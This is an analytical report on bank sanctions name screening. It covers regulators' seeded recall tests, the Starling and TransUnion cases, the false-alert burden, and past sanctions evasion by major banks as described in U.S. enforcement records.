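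AML Analytics' *Sanctions Screening Regulatory Requirements in 2026* summarises more recent reviews by Gibraltar's Gambling Commissioner and the UAE's Capital Market Authority, which tested 46 systems. Both found that systems performed well on exact names and less well or less consistently on other forms. In Gibraltar, some firms missed even exact entries. AML Analytics sells such tests, and ran the one in Jersey, so it has a commercial interest in reporting poor results. But every pair of figures in the table also shows a drop from unchanged to altered names.

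A high score doesn't always mean a system is good, because a bank can raise its recall by lowering its threshold. CBUAE found that some institutions had done this without regard for the number of alerts, and warned that staff with too many false matches to review may overlook a true one. The Jersey test therefore also measured how many alerts each system raised per name.

### The FCA's 90% and 75%

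The most recent British figures are harder to interpret. They come from tests the FCA runs on firms with a program it built itself. *Sanctions systems and controls* (FCA, 2023) introduced the program. At that time, some firms' systems raised no alert for certain names on the British list, and some of those firms could not reasonably justify this. Overall, according to the FCA's May 2026 report, 90% of the alerts raised during testing for exact name matches correctly identified the relevant sanctioned party, compared with 75% of the alerts for names in slightly different forms, such as minor spelling variations. Both figures improved during the testing.

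These are shares of alerts, so they resemble precision more than recall. If a supervisor plants 100 listed names and the system raises 60 alerts, 54 of them for the right party, 90% of the alerts are correct but recall is only 54%. Extra false alerts would lower the share of correct alerts without lowering recall.

The FCA presents the figures as evidence of how well firms identify sanctioned parties, so it may have meant something close to recall. It does not say how many names it planted or how many raised no alert, and without those numbers nobody can convert one measure into the other. The safest conclusion is that British firms, like Guernsey's, do noticeably worse when the spelling of a name changes slightly. In one of the FCA's cases, a retail bank's rules for sound and spelling did not recognise legitimate variants of a person's name, so the bank processed payments after that person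 came under sanctions.

### How a screen misses an exact name

Screens sometimes miss a listed name because their copy of the list lacks it. The FCA found errors and omissions in lists from outside vendors and traced them to poor data and transfers between systems. It also found late or failed updates. In Hong Kong, a few institutions did not know whether their system covered certain lists.

Some firms also missed names that the supervisor had planted unchanged, because their own software had altered the matching list entries. When these firms loaded the British list, they removed titles inconsistently or merged them into the name field, and the extra words pulled scores below the alert threshold. For example, if a bank's system stores the invented shipowner Daniil Orlov as "General Daniil Orlov", a customer file with his plain name is only 60% similar to it by edit distance, calculated the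 same way as for Smith's missing middle name.

The FCA found that some screening systems exclude one-word names and names containing digits by default, probably to limit false alerts. OFAC's concession for weak aliases has the same purpose, but it covers only aliases, whereas a blanket exclusion can remove the only name an entry has. Some firms could not show that senior staff had recently reviewed these exclusions, and several had to ask their vendor why the names had raised no alert.

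Screens can also miss long names. Some exceeded the system's character limit and triggered no alert, though the system passed others to staff to handle by hand. At a wholesale bank, the filter recognised ships only when a prefix or a set format accompanied the name, so it let through payments that mentioned the ships without either.

The customer's name may also never reach the screen. At another wholesale bank, a data feed between two internal systems failed, and a set of transactions went unscreened for an extended period. Routine monitoring did not detect the gap, and the bank found it only in a later internal review. Of 65 Jersey firms that answered a questionnaire in 2022, 19 said they did not reconcile their data feeds to make sure everything due for screening was included.

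A seeded test can easily miss a broken feed, because the planted names may go straight into the screening tool and bypass the systems that normally supply it. The JFSC said that its test did not cover data validation. A one-off test also doesn't measure the delay between screenings. In Guernsey's survey, 75% of firms screened their customers daily, but 3% screened once a year and 11% only after a triggering event. A listed person can hold an account for months at such a firm even if its software has perfect recall on the day it runs. Real recall on unaltered names may therefore be lower than the 96% or 97% in the published tests.

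### The Starling case

According to the FCA's *Final Notice* (2024) to Starling, a British app-based bank, a configuration error dating from July 2017 meant that the bank's screening system compared individual customers only with listed people who had UK citizenship or residency. Those people made up 39 of the 3,088 parties on the British list, so the system could catch at most 1.3% of the list, even if it never missed a name it looked for.

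The FCA had noticed part of this problem long before Starling fixed it. In March 2021 it wrote to Starling that the bank's policy was to screen customers against UK, EU, UN and US lists, but that in practice the bank checked them only against listed people known to live in the UK or have links to it. Starling had accepted, with little explanation, the risk of opening an account for a sanctioned person who had moved to the UK without the authorities noticing.

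The setting stayed in place for almost two more years. In January 2023 Starling's compliance staff began a full review and found that the system had raised no sanctions alerts for individual customers since 1 July 2022. The bank had about three million customers or more during those seven months, so even a well-tuned screen should have produced regular false alerts. But Starling's managers received no regular figures on alert volumes, which could have shown them that there were none.

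After the repair, Starling rescreened its 3.5 million active customers in two weeks, and the system raised about 48,000 alerts. The bank found that at least one listed person had opened an account. The review also found faults unrelated to the missing names. Starling screened customers only after they had opened an account, and then only once every 14 days, an interval left over from when the bank was much smaller. It screened only some of its cross-border payments, using a tool designed for customers.

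A simple seeded test would have exposed the main fault in Starling's screening system. If the bank had run 100 random names from the British list through the system unchanged, about 99 would have passed without an alert. The bank had no formal method for testing the system and no record of any tests. The FCA fined Starling for these and other failings.

Regulators disagree somewhat on how often banks should repeat such tests, though testing at any frequency would have revealed Starling's error. In 2018 HKMA said that testing once a year or every few years gave too little assurance because lists and settings change between tests. HKMA's *Regulatory feedback and updates* (2026) advises banks to match the frequency to the risk and have independent experts do the testing.

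### When the evader chooses the alteration

Like inherited spellings, the alterations in a supervisor's test aren't aimed at the screen's weak points, as an informed evader's would be. To compare the two, let c(n, a) be 1 if the screen catches listed name n after alteration a, and 0 if it doesn't. If both the program and the evader draw on the same set of alterations, then:

Recall in the test = the average of c(n, a) over all names and all alterations

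Recall against the informed evader = the average over all names of the lowest c(n, a) for each name

A name's lowest value can't be higher than its average, so the second figure can't exceed the first. It therefore makes sense to treat a test score as an upper bound on recall against a motivated evader.

The bound may be very loose. Suppose each of 100 names has ten possible alterations, and a screen catches 900 of the 1,000 results, or 90%. If all 100 misses belong to ten names, the other 90 people have no alteration that works, so recall against informed evaders stays at 90%. If every name has exactly one miss, all 100 people can get through and recall is zero. If misses fall independently at random, the chance that the screen catches all ten alterations of a name is 0.9^10, so recall is about 35%.

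Real screens are probably nearer the bad end of that range, because their misses tend to depend on how the name was changed. A screen that uses edit distance alone will catch most single-letter changes but miss a dropped middle name for nearly everyone who has one. Huyut's fuzzy screen, for example, caught nearly all the typing errors but missed many Turkish spellings of Arabic names. Such a weakness only partly lowers a system's average score, but everyone whose name allows that change can exploit it.

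Evaders have other options that the tests leave out. They can make more than one change to a name, whereas Guernsey's program made only one. They can also choose their bank, and an average over 21 firms reveals little about the weakest one. One of Jersey's 23 firms had no fuzzy matching.

There are also good arguments against the upper bound. It assumes that the evader knows what the screen misses, but banks don't publish their thresholds. Testing the screen is risky because the bank may freeze the money and report a failed attempt to the authorities. An evader who picks one alteration blindly faces something like the average detection rate across alterations, not the lowest. In that case, the test score is an ordinary estimate of recall, which could be too high or too low depending on how closely evaders' guesses resemble the program's changes.

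An evader may also have fewer spellings to choose from than the program does. A customer has to open an account in a name that matches an identity document, which rules out most random deletions and swaps. If a screen handles those changes worst, its recall against real customers could be higher than its test score. Spelling can vary more in payments, because the name arrives as text from another bank. But a cross-border payment may pass through several banks, and the name has to get past each bank's screen. Gibraltar's regulator found that the same technology gave materially different results depending on its configuration, so a spelling that passes one bank's screen won't necessarily pass the next.

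A real customer's birth date and nationality, which a bare name in a test file may lack, generally don't rescue a poor name match. The Payments Association's *Customer screening and the practical limits of fuzzy matching* describes a test of two widely used screening engines, both of which searched by name and used the other details only to confirm or reject the results. Even when the software correctly flags a listed name, staff may dismiss the alert. The FCA found staff who had wrongly done so, and a seeded test of the software doesn't count those losses.

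The upper bound is therefore sound for someone who knows the rule, can use at least the alterations in the test and faces a single screen. It is less reliable for bank customers, who have little information about the screen and must use the name on their passport. Chatbot users face neither limit because they can retry a reworded request in seconds, so there is less reason to doubt the bound for them. For banks, a better test would draw its alterations from spellings that appear on real documents and report recall separately for each type. A single average over typing errors, missing words and foreign spellings doesn't show which type the screen misses most often, which is the type an informed evader would use.

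## The burden of false alerts

A bank can lower its match threshold to catch more altered names, but its software will then flag more innocent customers. Because innocent customers far outnumber listed ones, even a very low error rate among them produces most of the alerts.

Suppose a bank has a million customers, ten of whom are on a sanctions list. Its screen has a recall of 90%, so it flags nine of the ten. The false positive rate is 0.5%, so it also flags about 5,000 of the other 999,990 customers. Precision is 9 out of 5,009, or 0.18%. Reviewers work through about 557 alerts for each true one. If each alert takes ten minutes to review, finding one listed customer takes about 93 hours.

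The general formula, with b for the base rate, r for recall and f for the false positive rate, is:

Precision = (b × r) / (b × r + (1 − b) × f)

The table changes one input at a time.

| | True alerts | False alerts | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 9 | 5,000 | 0.18% |
| Recall rises to 100% | 10 | 5,000 | 0.20% |
| Recall falls to 45% | 4.5 | 5,000 | 0.09% |
| False positive rate falls to 0.05% | 9 | 500 | 1.8% |
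| False positive rate rises to 5% | 9 | 50,000 | 0.018% |
| 100 listed customers | 90 | 5,000 | 1.8% |
| One listed customer | 0.9 | 5,000 | 0.018% |

When targets are this rare, making them ten times more common has almost the same effect on precision as cutting the false positive rate tenfold. Raising recall helps much less because it is already high. The bank can't control how common targets are, so only a lower false positive rate can improve precision much. For even half the alerts to be correct, the screen could flag no more than nine innocent customers in a million.

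Reviewers can't tell from the number of alerts how many listed customers a screen misses. Listed customers are so rare that a screen that misses more than half of them produces about as many alerts as one that misses none. The same is true of any filter that looks for something rare, including a keyword filter on a chatbot's outputs.

### Firms that have found nobody

The example's figure of ten listed customers in a million is invented and may be too high. The UAE central bank searched about 15 million customer records and found at most 18 genuine matches, or just over one per million. At that rate, the screen in the example would raise about one true alert and 5,000 false ones. Starling's repaired system raised one alert for every 73 customers, and Starling found at least one listed person among its customers.

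The FCA's figures also suggest that true matches are rare. Among screening firms that file financial crime returns, 95% had found no customer match since 2022, and 98% had found no payment match. These percentages don't refer to the 150 or more firms whose systems the FCA assessed. Exactly which filing firms they cover is unclear, because the FCA gives them straight after saying that 70% of firms filing returns used automated screening and 81% repeated their customer checks. They also count a small broker the same as a large bank.

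The meaning of "no true match" depends heavily on a firm's size. If ten customers in a million are listed, spread evenly across firms, and every screen has 90% recall, a firm with 1,000 customers has a 99% chance of finding nobody. The chance is about 41% with 100,000 customers and about one in 8,000 with a million. At the UAE's lower rate, even the firm with a million customers would find nobody about a third of the time. Most small firms would therefore report no true match even if their screens worked very well.

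Deterrence could produce the same result. A shipowner who knows he is on the list has little reason to apply for an account in his own name. In suspected breaches reported to the FCA, listed people had reached financial services through relatives, close associates, intermediaries and chains of companies. If a bank screens such a relative, it finds no match, which is correct because the relative isn't listed. Listed people do have money in Britain, as the £37 billion of frozen assets shows. But a few large firms could hold most of it, and some of the owners were probably customers before they were listed.

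The screens may also have missed people. Weak screening and poor handling of alerts were the most common causes of the suspected breaches that firms reported to the FCA. Firms can also be slow to discover breaches. Of those reported in 2025, 35% involved activity from earlier years, so some firms that have found nobody may still find someone later.

The percentages alone don't show how many listed customers the screens missed. If 5% of firms each found one, it could be that 5.6% of firms had one and the screens caught 90% of them, or that 10% had one and the screens caught half. Seeded tests are much better evidence of the miss rate.

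### Where the 90% figure comes from

*Accuracy improvement in financial sanction screening* says in its abstract and introduction that more than 90% of alerts are false, but gives no measurement or source for the figure. The figure is therefore weak evidence about any particular bank.

As a minimum, though, 90% is very plausible. In the example with ten listed customers in a million, the false share would drop to 90% only if the screen flagged no more than 81 innocent people, instead of 5,000. At a firm that has never found a true match, every alert has been false as far as the firm knows. The real figure for customer screening is probably well above 90% at most firms, and it is a poor measure of how good their software is.

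### Sandra Cortez and Sergio Ramirez

A bank's false alerts mostly stay inside the bank, but TransUnion, one of the three largest American credit bureaus, sold its alerts to other businesses. Two lawsuits made public how the alerts worked and how they affected the people flagged.

In 2002, TransUnion began offering lenders and car dealers an extra check with each credit report, to help them avoid doing business with anyone on the SDN List. *Ramirez v. TransUnion LLC* (2020), a Ninth Circuit federal appeals court opinion, explains that a vendor's software compared only first and last names, and flagged similar names as well as identical ones. Sanctions data was the only kind that TransUnion matched by name alone. Before adding a tax lien or bankruptcy judgment to someone's report, for example, it required at least one other detail to match, such as an address or birth date.

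In March 2005, Sandra Cortez, who was born in Chicago and had an excellent credit score, went to a Colorado dealership to buy a car, according to the federal appeals court ruling in *Cortez v. Trans Union, LLC* (3d Cir. 2010). Her credit report had eight entries matching her name to OFAC's list, all for a Sandra Cortes Quintero. The finance manager, who had never seen such an alert, asked whether she had ever lived abroad and said he would have to check with the FBI. Meanwhile, the dealership held her keys and down payment. She got the car that evening, after six and a half hours at the dealership by her own count.

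Cortez then contacted TransUnion four times to have the alerts removed. The company told her there were none on her report, because the version it sent to consumers left them out. The dealership's version still had four entries that June, and so did the one a landlord obtained a year later.

A jury awarded Cortez $50,000 for the harm and $750,000 in punitive damages. The trial judge cut the punitive damages to $100,000. The Third Circuit upheld the result in August 2010, saying the jury could reasonably conclude that TransUnion should have taken further steps, such as comparing birth dates. Cortez was born in 1944 and the listed woman in 1971. The credit report of June 2005, reproduced in the Supreme Court's *Joint Appendix* (2021), a collection of documents from the later case, shows both dates.

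OFAC had concerns too, and in October 2010 its director wrote to TransUnion that innocent people were still complaining about screening products attached to credit reports. The director warned that a product without "rudimentary checks" against false positives "can create more confusion than clarity". TransUnion replied in February 2011 that it already ignored one-word aliases and required at least two parts of a name to agree. It also said that auditors and examiners had told several of its customers to flag more transactions. TransUnion had an interest in saying so and named no examiner, but an incentive to flag more is plausible, because a bank may be fined for missing a listed person, while some of the harm from a false alert falls on other people.

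By then TransUnion had tightened its matching. According to the Ninth Circuit, the changes included requiring first and last names to match exactly, and they cut the "false-positive rate" from about 5% to about 0.5%. TransUnion's letter to OFAC shows that the lower figure is a share of all searches, not of alerts. The letter also says that the software still treated Mohammad and Muhammad as possible matches, so the rule may have been less strict than the court thought. Even after these changes, TransUnion could not confirm that a single alert it had ever sold was correct, though it might not have heard about a true match because it left the checking to its customers.

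An exact-match rule would have prevented the false alert for Cortez but not the one for Sergio Ramirez, because two men on the list shared his first name and surname. In February 2011, Ramirez went with his wife and father-in-law to buy a Nissan in Dublin, California. The salesman told him he was on "a terrorist list" and refused to sell him the car, so his wife bought it in her own name. Ramirez later cancelled a family trip to Mexico. Two other checks for the same dealer, one of them in a credit report from TransUnion's competitor Experian, found no match for him.

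TransUnion's staff studied possible remedies that year. In one internal analysis, they advised against using birth dates because no simple rule would remove only false positives. After a legal review in July, the staff proposed discarding any match in which the birth years were more than ten years apart. Ramirez was born in 1976 and the two listed men in 1951 and 1964, so the rule would have cleared him of both matches, and it would also have cleared Cortez.

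*Accuracy improvement in financial sanction screening* describes a common practice among Dutch banks in which the name contributes 70% of the match score and the date and place of birth contribute 15% each. A customer with the same name as a listed person but different birth details scores 70, so a threshold of 80 would not raise a false alert. But a listed person whose customer record lacks those details would also score 70 and be missed.

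Ramirez sued on behalf of himself and 8,184 other people. All of them had asked TransUnion for their own credit report between January and July 2011 and received a separate letter saying that their name was a potential match. Many other people were flagged but were not included because they never asked for their report. The jury gave every member of the class $7,337.30, of which $984.22 was statutory damages and the rest punitive. The total came to more than $60 million. The Ninth Circuit reduced the punitive damages, bringing the total to about $40 million.

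In *TransUnion LLC v. Ramirez* (2021), the Supreme Court then decided, five to four, that most of the class could not sue for damages in federal court. TransUnion had sent the reports of 1,853 people to potential creditors during those seven months. The majority compared this with defamation, in which someone tells others a damaging falsehood, and held that these people had suffered a real injury. The other 6,332 had misleading alerts in their files, but TransUnion had not sent their reports to any potential creditor in that period, so they could not sue over accuracy. Only Ramirez could sue over the confusing letters. The court reversed the judgment and sent the case back to the lower courts.

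The ruling was about who could sue and did not endorse name-only matching. TransUnion had asked its vendor for better software, which arrived in 2013. Yet a new lawsuit in August 2020, described in the National Law Review, alleged that the company was still matching only on first and last names and ignoring available birth dates.

### How false alerts lead to missed names

False alerts also make a bank more likely to miss listed customers. A bank finds a listed customer only if the software raises an alert and a reviewer recognises the match, so its overall recall is the product of the two rates. If the software flags 90% of listed customers and reviewers recognise 98% of those, the bank finds 88.2%.

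Suppose the bank lowers its threshold so that the software flags 95% of true matches. The number of false alerts quadruples, and the hurried reviewers now recognise only 90% of the true matches that reach them. The bank therefore finds 85.5% of all true matches, fewer than before. With these invented percentages, the lower threshold helps only if reviewers miss no more than about 7% of the true matches they receive.

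Large numbers of false alerts also typically leave a backlog of uninvestigated alerts, according to CBUAE's *Sanctions Screening Testing Thematic Review Lessons Learned and Expectations* (2021). A true match can wait in that backlog while the customer's account stays open.

Delays are common even when the number of alerts is not unusually high. About 44% of firms told the FCA that they resolve customer-name alerts within one working day on average, but more than a quarter take three to five days. At one retail bank, the software correctly raised alerts after the government had added someone to the sanctions list, but the bank processed or released transactions before staff restricted the accounts. The FCA blamed weak prioritisation, poor handovers between teams and manual processes that failed when fewer people were working.

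Pressure to clear alerts quickly can also change how staff review them. A wholesale bank processed salary payments linked to work on ships that were associated with listed people. Its analysts, trying to meet internal targets, did not escalate cases to sanctions specialists as required. As a result, their checks were incomplete and they missed the connection to the ships' listed owner. The FCA doesn't say how many false alerts those analysts had to clear, so the case is evidence about targets more than about fatigue. But a bank with fewer false alerts would have less reason to set such targets.

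Ordinary accuracy measures won't reveal careless reviewing. In the example with ten listed customers in a million, a reviewer who dismissed every alert unread would be right 99.8% of the time. At the many firms that have found nobody since 2022, such a reviewer might have a perfect record. A bank could test its reviewers by adding listed names to the queue, as supervisors do when they test the software, and counting how many they dismiss.

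A bank with too few reviewers might instead raise its threshold until its staff can handle the number of alerts. The backlog would disappear, but the software would miss more altered names. CBUAE, however, expects a bank that prioritizes catching names to show that it has enough staff to handle the extra alerts without making worse decisions. Banks could reduce false alerts by other means, such as comparing birth dates or using language models like those in Huyut's experiment, which would ease the choice between hiring staff and missing names.

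### Words in the payment message

Some firms screen for words other than names. The FCA found firms searching the free-text fields of payments, where a customer might write the payment's purpose, to find signs of high-risk goods and countries. Other firms were first assessing whether searching for particular goods would add anything useful.

Searching payments for keywords is closer to a chatbot's word list than name matching is, and its false alerts are harder to clear. If a bank stops payments containing the word "Damascus", it will hold rent for a flat on Damascus Road and payment for a Damascus steel kitchen knife. A reviewer can often dismiss a false name match by comparing two birth dates, but no other field in the payment shows what "Damascus" means. The reviewer has to work out the meaning from the rest of the message or ask the customer, and there is no time to ask when an instant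 payment must arrive within seconds.

Requiring more context around a keyword reduces false alerts but can also cause misses. Ships often have ordinary names, so a filter that flagged a listed ship called Aurora wherever the word appeared would also stop payments to women called Aurora. Requiring a ship's prefix before the name would prevent that, but a rule of this kind caused the wholesale bank's filter to miss ship names written without one.

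Messages about forbidden trade may also contain none of the listed words. A retail bank in the FCA's report had a new client that received money from intermediaries linked to suspected Russian fuel shipments. The payment messages contained no explicit warning signs, so no word list would have caught them from their text alone. The bank noticed the problem because the client's stated business didn't fit the companies paying it, which were involved in transporting oil.

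## Deliberate evasion of a name list

Evasion means changing a name, a message or the party to a transaction because a filter, or the law behind it, would otherwise stop the payment. A clerk's accidental typo is not evasion, and neither is a customer's use of the spelling on his passport. To distinguish evasion from accident and custom, investigators can look for habits that appear only where the filter matters. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Factual Statement* (2009), part of the Swiss bank Credit Suisse's settlement, the bank sent about 95% of its Iran-related customer payments in dollars by a common method that kept the customers' names from American banks. It used that method for only about 60% of payments that had no sanctions connection.

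A listed party can respell its name, leave it out, adopt a new one, or have someone else act for it. Fuzzy matching helps only against respelling, because the other methods leave nothing that resembles the entry on the list.

### Taking the names out

Between 2009 and 2014, Lloyds, Credit Suisse, Standard Chartered, HSBC and BNP Paribas settled with American authorities over years of hiding the parties to dollar payments. A foreign bank usually needs a bank in the United States to move dollars for it, and that bank knows only what the payment message contains. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Statement of Facts* on BNP Paribas, the U.S. bank's software searches the message for listed names, embargoed countries and any other words or numbers that point to a sanctioned party. The software was therefore partly a keyword filter, and much of what the European banks removed was the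 word "Iran" or "Sudan", or the name of a bank there. When Lloyds later compared its payments with OFAC's terrorism and weapons lists, it found no confirmed matches.

The U.S. Department of Justice's *Deferred Prosecution Agreement* (2009) describes how, from June 1995, Lloyds' staff took Iranian banks' messages out of the automatic system, printed them, and crossed out the references to Iran, including the field that identifies the originating bank. Colleagues typed the edited messages back in, so the payments seemed to the American bank to come from Lloyds. In 2002 Lloyds told the Iranian banks to do the editing themselves by entering a dot or a hyphen in the originating bank field. The banks couldn't leave the field empty, because Lloyds' system would have filled in the name. Staff called the practice "repairing" or "stripping", according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Lloyds TSB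 Bank Plc Agrees to Forfeit $350 Million* (2009).

The other banks also kept sanctioned parties' names out of payment messages. Sanctioned customers of HSBC's European arm added notes to their payments such as "do not mention our name in NY". The notes diverted the messages into a "repair queue", where staff deleted references to sanctioned parties, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Statement of Facts* (2012). Standard Chartered replaced names with special characters and told one customer to identify itself by the London bank's own code, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Standard Chartered Bank Agrees to Forfeit $227 Million for Illegal Transactions*. Credit Suisse wrote "Order of a Customer" in place of the Iranian sender's name.

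Credit Suisse also used substitute names. At an Iranian bank's request, it opened an account in January 2004 under an abbreviation made of the bank's initials and "PLC". Its London asset managers gave a Libyan state investment company the code name "Iron" and called a development bank in Khartoum "Wood". Edit-distance scores don't help detect names like these, but a substitute works only until somebody learns what it stands for. American banks began stopping payments once they understood the abbreviations. One Credit Suisse employee, who had trained at the Bank of New York, warned colleagues that if that bank linked an account number to its Iranian owner, its filter would catch every later payment containing the number.

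Banks could also hide the names without altering any text by using a cover payment, which splits a transfer into two messages. One names all the parties and goes directly to the recipient's bank. The other moves the money through the United States, and at that time it didn't have to name the customer. In a serial payment, the names travel through the American bank along with the money.

Credit Suisse's records allow a rough comparison of the two methods. Excluding hundreds of Libyan payments, the bank sent 88 payments for parties on the SDN List through American banks. Twenty were serial payments, whose messages named the listed party, and American banks blocked all of them. The other 68 were cover payments, whose messages to the American banks left the name out, and none were blocked. Recall was 100% for serial payments, zero for cover payments, and 23% overall. This was not a controlled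 test, because Credit Suisse chose the method for each payment. Its investigators also found the payments by comparing the bank's own messages with OFAC's lists, so they could have missed listed parties who used other names. But no change to the matching threshold in New York could have caught the 68, because the filters there never received the names. The remedy was to change the message format, which now generally requires the sender's details in cover payments made for customers.

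### Hiding payments that were legal

Many of the concealed payments broke no sanctions law. Until November 2008, an American bank could lawfully pass on certain Iran-related dollar payments between two non-Iranian foreign banks. Standard Chartered quotes OFAC's finding that its omissions affected about 60,000 payments related to Iran, worth $250 billion, and that "the vast majority" did not appear to be violations. Apparent violations came to about $24 million for Iranian parties and $109 million for parties from other countries. HSBC likewise concealed the Iranian connection in otherwise permissible payments, a category worth some $20 billion.

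The banks hid lawful payments partly because they expected American banks to stop them anyway. Credit Suisse employees believed the Bank of New York would refuse anything connected with Iran, legal or not. HSBC's European arm worried that serial payments would be blocked or rejected, and that Iranian banks would take their business elsewhere because of the extra cost. A filter that stops too much can therefore give people with lawful business a reason to evade it. It also makes evasion harder to recognise, because a payment with a missing name is then more likely to be legal than forbidden.

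The settlements covered very different amounts of business:

| Bank | Year | Payments at issue | Main penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lloyds | 2009 | About $350 million | $350 million |
| Credit Suisse | 2009 | Over $1.6 billion | $536 million |
| Standard Chartered | 2012 | Over $200 million | About $670 million in total |
| HSBC | 2012 | About $660 million | $1.256 billion, partly for money-laundering failures |
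| BNP Paribas | 2014 | Over $8.8 billion | Over $8.8 billion, plus a $140 million fine |

The payment figures aren't strictly comparable. Standard Chartered's $200 million includes payments that American banks should have stopped to investigate, whereas OFAC counted only $133 million in apparent violations. The Los Angeles Times' *HSBC to pay $1.9 billion to settle U.S. money-laundering case* reports Standard Chartered's total penalty, which also includes money for New York State's financial regulator. The U.S. Department of Justice's *HSBC Holdings Plc. and HSBC Bank USA N.A. Admit to Anti-Money Laundering* shows that HSBC's forfeiture covers its failure to notice Mexican and Colombian drug money, so it is a poor measure of the penalty for stripping alone.

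### Someone else's name

BNP Paribas also hid its Sudanese clients behind what its Geneva staff called "satellite banks". These were banks outside Sudan and the United States that had no corporate connection with BNP Paribas. A Sudanese bank first moved dollars to a satellite bank's account inside BNP Paribas in Geneva, where no American filter applied. The satellite bank then sent the money through New York in its own name. Staff often had the satellite bank wait a day or two between the two transfers, so that nobody would connect them. The U.S. Department of Justice found that the arrangement had no business purpose except evasion, and that it moved billions of dollars.

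The message that reached New York correctly named the bank that had sent it. Even a screen with perfect spelling rules and a complete list would have passed the payment, because the satellite bank was not sanctioned. Smaller businesses can do something similar by setting up a new company. SIS, whose name Apple's software had failed to match, moved apps to a company formed days after SIS was added to the sanctions list.

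### Blocked companies that are on no list

Under the 50 percent rule, which OFAC restated in its *Revised Guidance on Entities Owned by Persons* (2014), an American bank must treat a company as blocked if blocked parties together own half or more of it, directly or indirectly. The rule applies even if the company isn't on the SDN List, according to Subject to Inquiry's *Unpacking OFAC's Revised Guidance Regarding Its 50 Percent Rule* (2014). OFAC had used a 50% test since 2008, but White & Case's *OFAC Issues Revised Guidance* reports that it had informally advised that the stakes of several blocked owners with less than half each were not added together. Until August 2014, two listed partners with 25% each could therefore keep their company outside the automatic rule.

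Suppose that OFAC lists the shipowner Daniil Orlov, and that no other listed person owns any part of these invented companies:

| Company | Relevant owner | Blocked? | Orlov's share of the profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alder Holdings | Orlov, 60% | Yes | 60% |
| Birch Marine | Alder, 50% | Yes | 30% |
| Cedar Fuels | Birch, 50% | Yes | 15% |

Alder is blocked because Orlov owns 60% of it. Alder then counts as a blocked owner, so its 50% stake in Birch blocks Birch, and Birch's 50% stake in Cedar blocks Cedar. Orlov's share of Cedar's profits is only 15% (0.6 × 0.5 × 0.5), but the rule applies the 50% test at each step instead of multiplying the stakes.

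If Orlov had sold 11% of Alder to an unlisted friend before OFAC listed him, he would own 49%, and Alder would not be blocked. Cleary Gottlieb's *OFAC Issues New Guidance on Entities Owned by Blocked Persons* explains that stakes held by a company that isn't blocked don't count in later ownership calculations, so Birch and Cedar wouldn't be blocked either. Yet the sale would reduce Orlov's share of Cedar's profits only from 15% to about 12%. The three companies' names would stay the same, so a name screen would give them the same scores before and after the sale.

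Property that a bank has already blocked stays blocked even if a sale later takes the listed owner's stake below half, according to JD Supra's *OFAC Issues New Guidance Regarding Status of Entities*. The rule covers ownership but not control, as Mondaq's *OFAC Revises SDN Ownership Guidance* notes, so it would not cover a company that Orlov runs but his friend owns. British firms must also check for control, which is harder to find in a company register. The FCA found that some struggled to identify who was behind a customer when the ownership had many layers or the payments went through intermediaries.

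Once a bank knows who owns Cedar Fuels, it can add the company to its internal list, and ordinary name matching will catch it. The FCA saw firms and their vendors do this. The method resembles adding an alias, but researchers have to find out who owns the company, and their work goes out of date whenever someone sells shares.

### Routes in British breach reports

The FCA has also studied the suspected breaches that firms have reported to it since 2024. It describes seven kinds of conduct that risked breaking sanctions:

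- moving money out of an account shortly after the government lists its owner
- reaching financial services through relatives, close associates or complex chains of companies
- using third parties, intermediaries or other banks to obscure a connection
- routing money through cryptoasset or e-money wallets
- withdrawing cash to carry to high-risk countries
- misdescribing goods or what the buyer will use them for
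- supplying false or incomplete trade documents

None of the seven depends on a misspelled name. A customer who empties an account on the day of the listing may be using their own correctly spelled name and relying on the bank to be slow. This pattern suggests that better fuzzy matching would help with only a small part of the evasion that British firms know about. It doesn't prove that listed people rarely respell their names, because firms can report only the breaches they notice.

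### What caught the cases that screening missed

The British firms that caught such cases mostly noticed behaviour that made no sense. Many banks use transaction monitoring, in which software looks for unusual patterns in payments over time. At one wholesale bank in the FCA's report, the software flagged a repeat payment between the same parties. Staff found that the payment was for controlled goods on their way to Russia. They searched older records and found a similar transaction that had passed the bank's screening because a logistics company in a third country had obscured the destination. The bank rejected and reported the later transaction and added the logistics company to its internal list.

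A payments firm noticed a pattern in customers' card top-ups. The top-ups looked legitimate, but investigators traced them through several payment processors to listed Russian banks and concluded that the processors were being used to hide the source. The firm blocked the processors and froze the balances. A retail bank used public sources to confirm its suspicion about a new client that received money from oil transporters.

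An insurer found a problem only when a customer made a claim after the policy had ended. It had obtained written assurances when it sold the cover, but staff saw inconsistencies and compared the paperwork with data on where the ship had sailed. They couldn't resolve their doubts, so they reported the case. Other firms reviewed high-risk customers' payments before and after major sanctions announcements, looking for trade that had suddenly changed route.

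The FCA chose these examples because somebody eventually noticed something, so they can't show what share of evasion such methods catch. Some of the detections also came late. The wholesale bank had already let one transaction through, and the insurer's policy had expired. The advantage of these methods is that they use information an evader can't change by editing a message, such as a ship's position or a customer's past behaviour, but they take longer than a payment screen allows.

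### What evasion costs

Getting past a bank's sanctions screening usually takes more than changing the spelling of a name. A customer needs identity documents that match the new spelling, and a company needs owners and directors who will keep its secret. A larger deception can take a lot of work, as the case of Aiotec, a Berlin supplier of industrial equipment, shows. According to OFAC (2024), Aiotec agreed in 2015 to buy a plastics plant in Australia from an American company for $9.7 million. It said the plant was going to Turkey, but two days after signing, it agreed to resell the plant to an Iranian company.

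The deception lasted four years and relied on three false end-user certificates, two shipping contracts that told the freight companies not to declare Iran as the destination, forged shipping papers and a Turkish company that posed as the buyer. The American seller banned resale to sanctioned countries in the contract, visited the supposed site in Turkey and spoke to the Turkish company's managing director. But it learned of the Iranian contract only in August 2018, when an anonymous source sent it the first page. The Australian owner and the American seller then shut Aiotec out of the site, but let it back in that November after it produced more false documents. The last shipment left for Iran in April 2019.

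Every extra participant might talk, as the anonymous source did. Aiotec later agreed to pay $14.55 million, but OFAC suspended $9.55 million on condition that the company improve its compliance. If it does, it will pay $5 million, about half the price of the plant. Individuals can also face criminal charges. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Standard Chartered Bank Admits to Illegally Processing Transactions* describes a later case against the bank, in which a former employee pleaded guilty to conspiracy and prosecutors obtained an indictment against an Iranian national.

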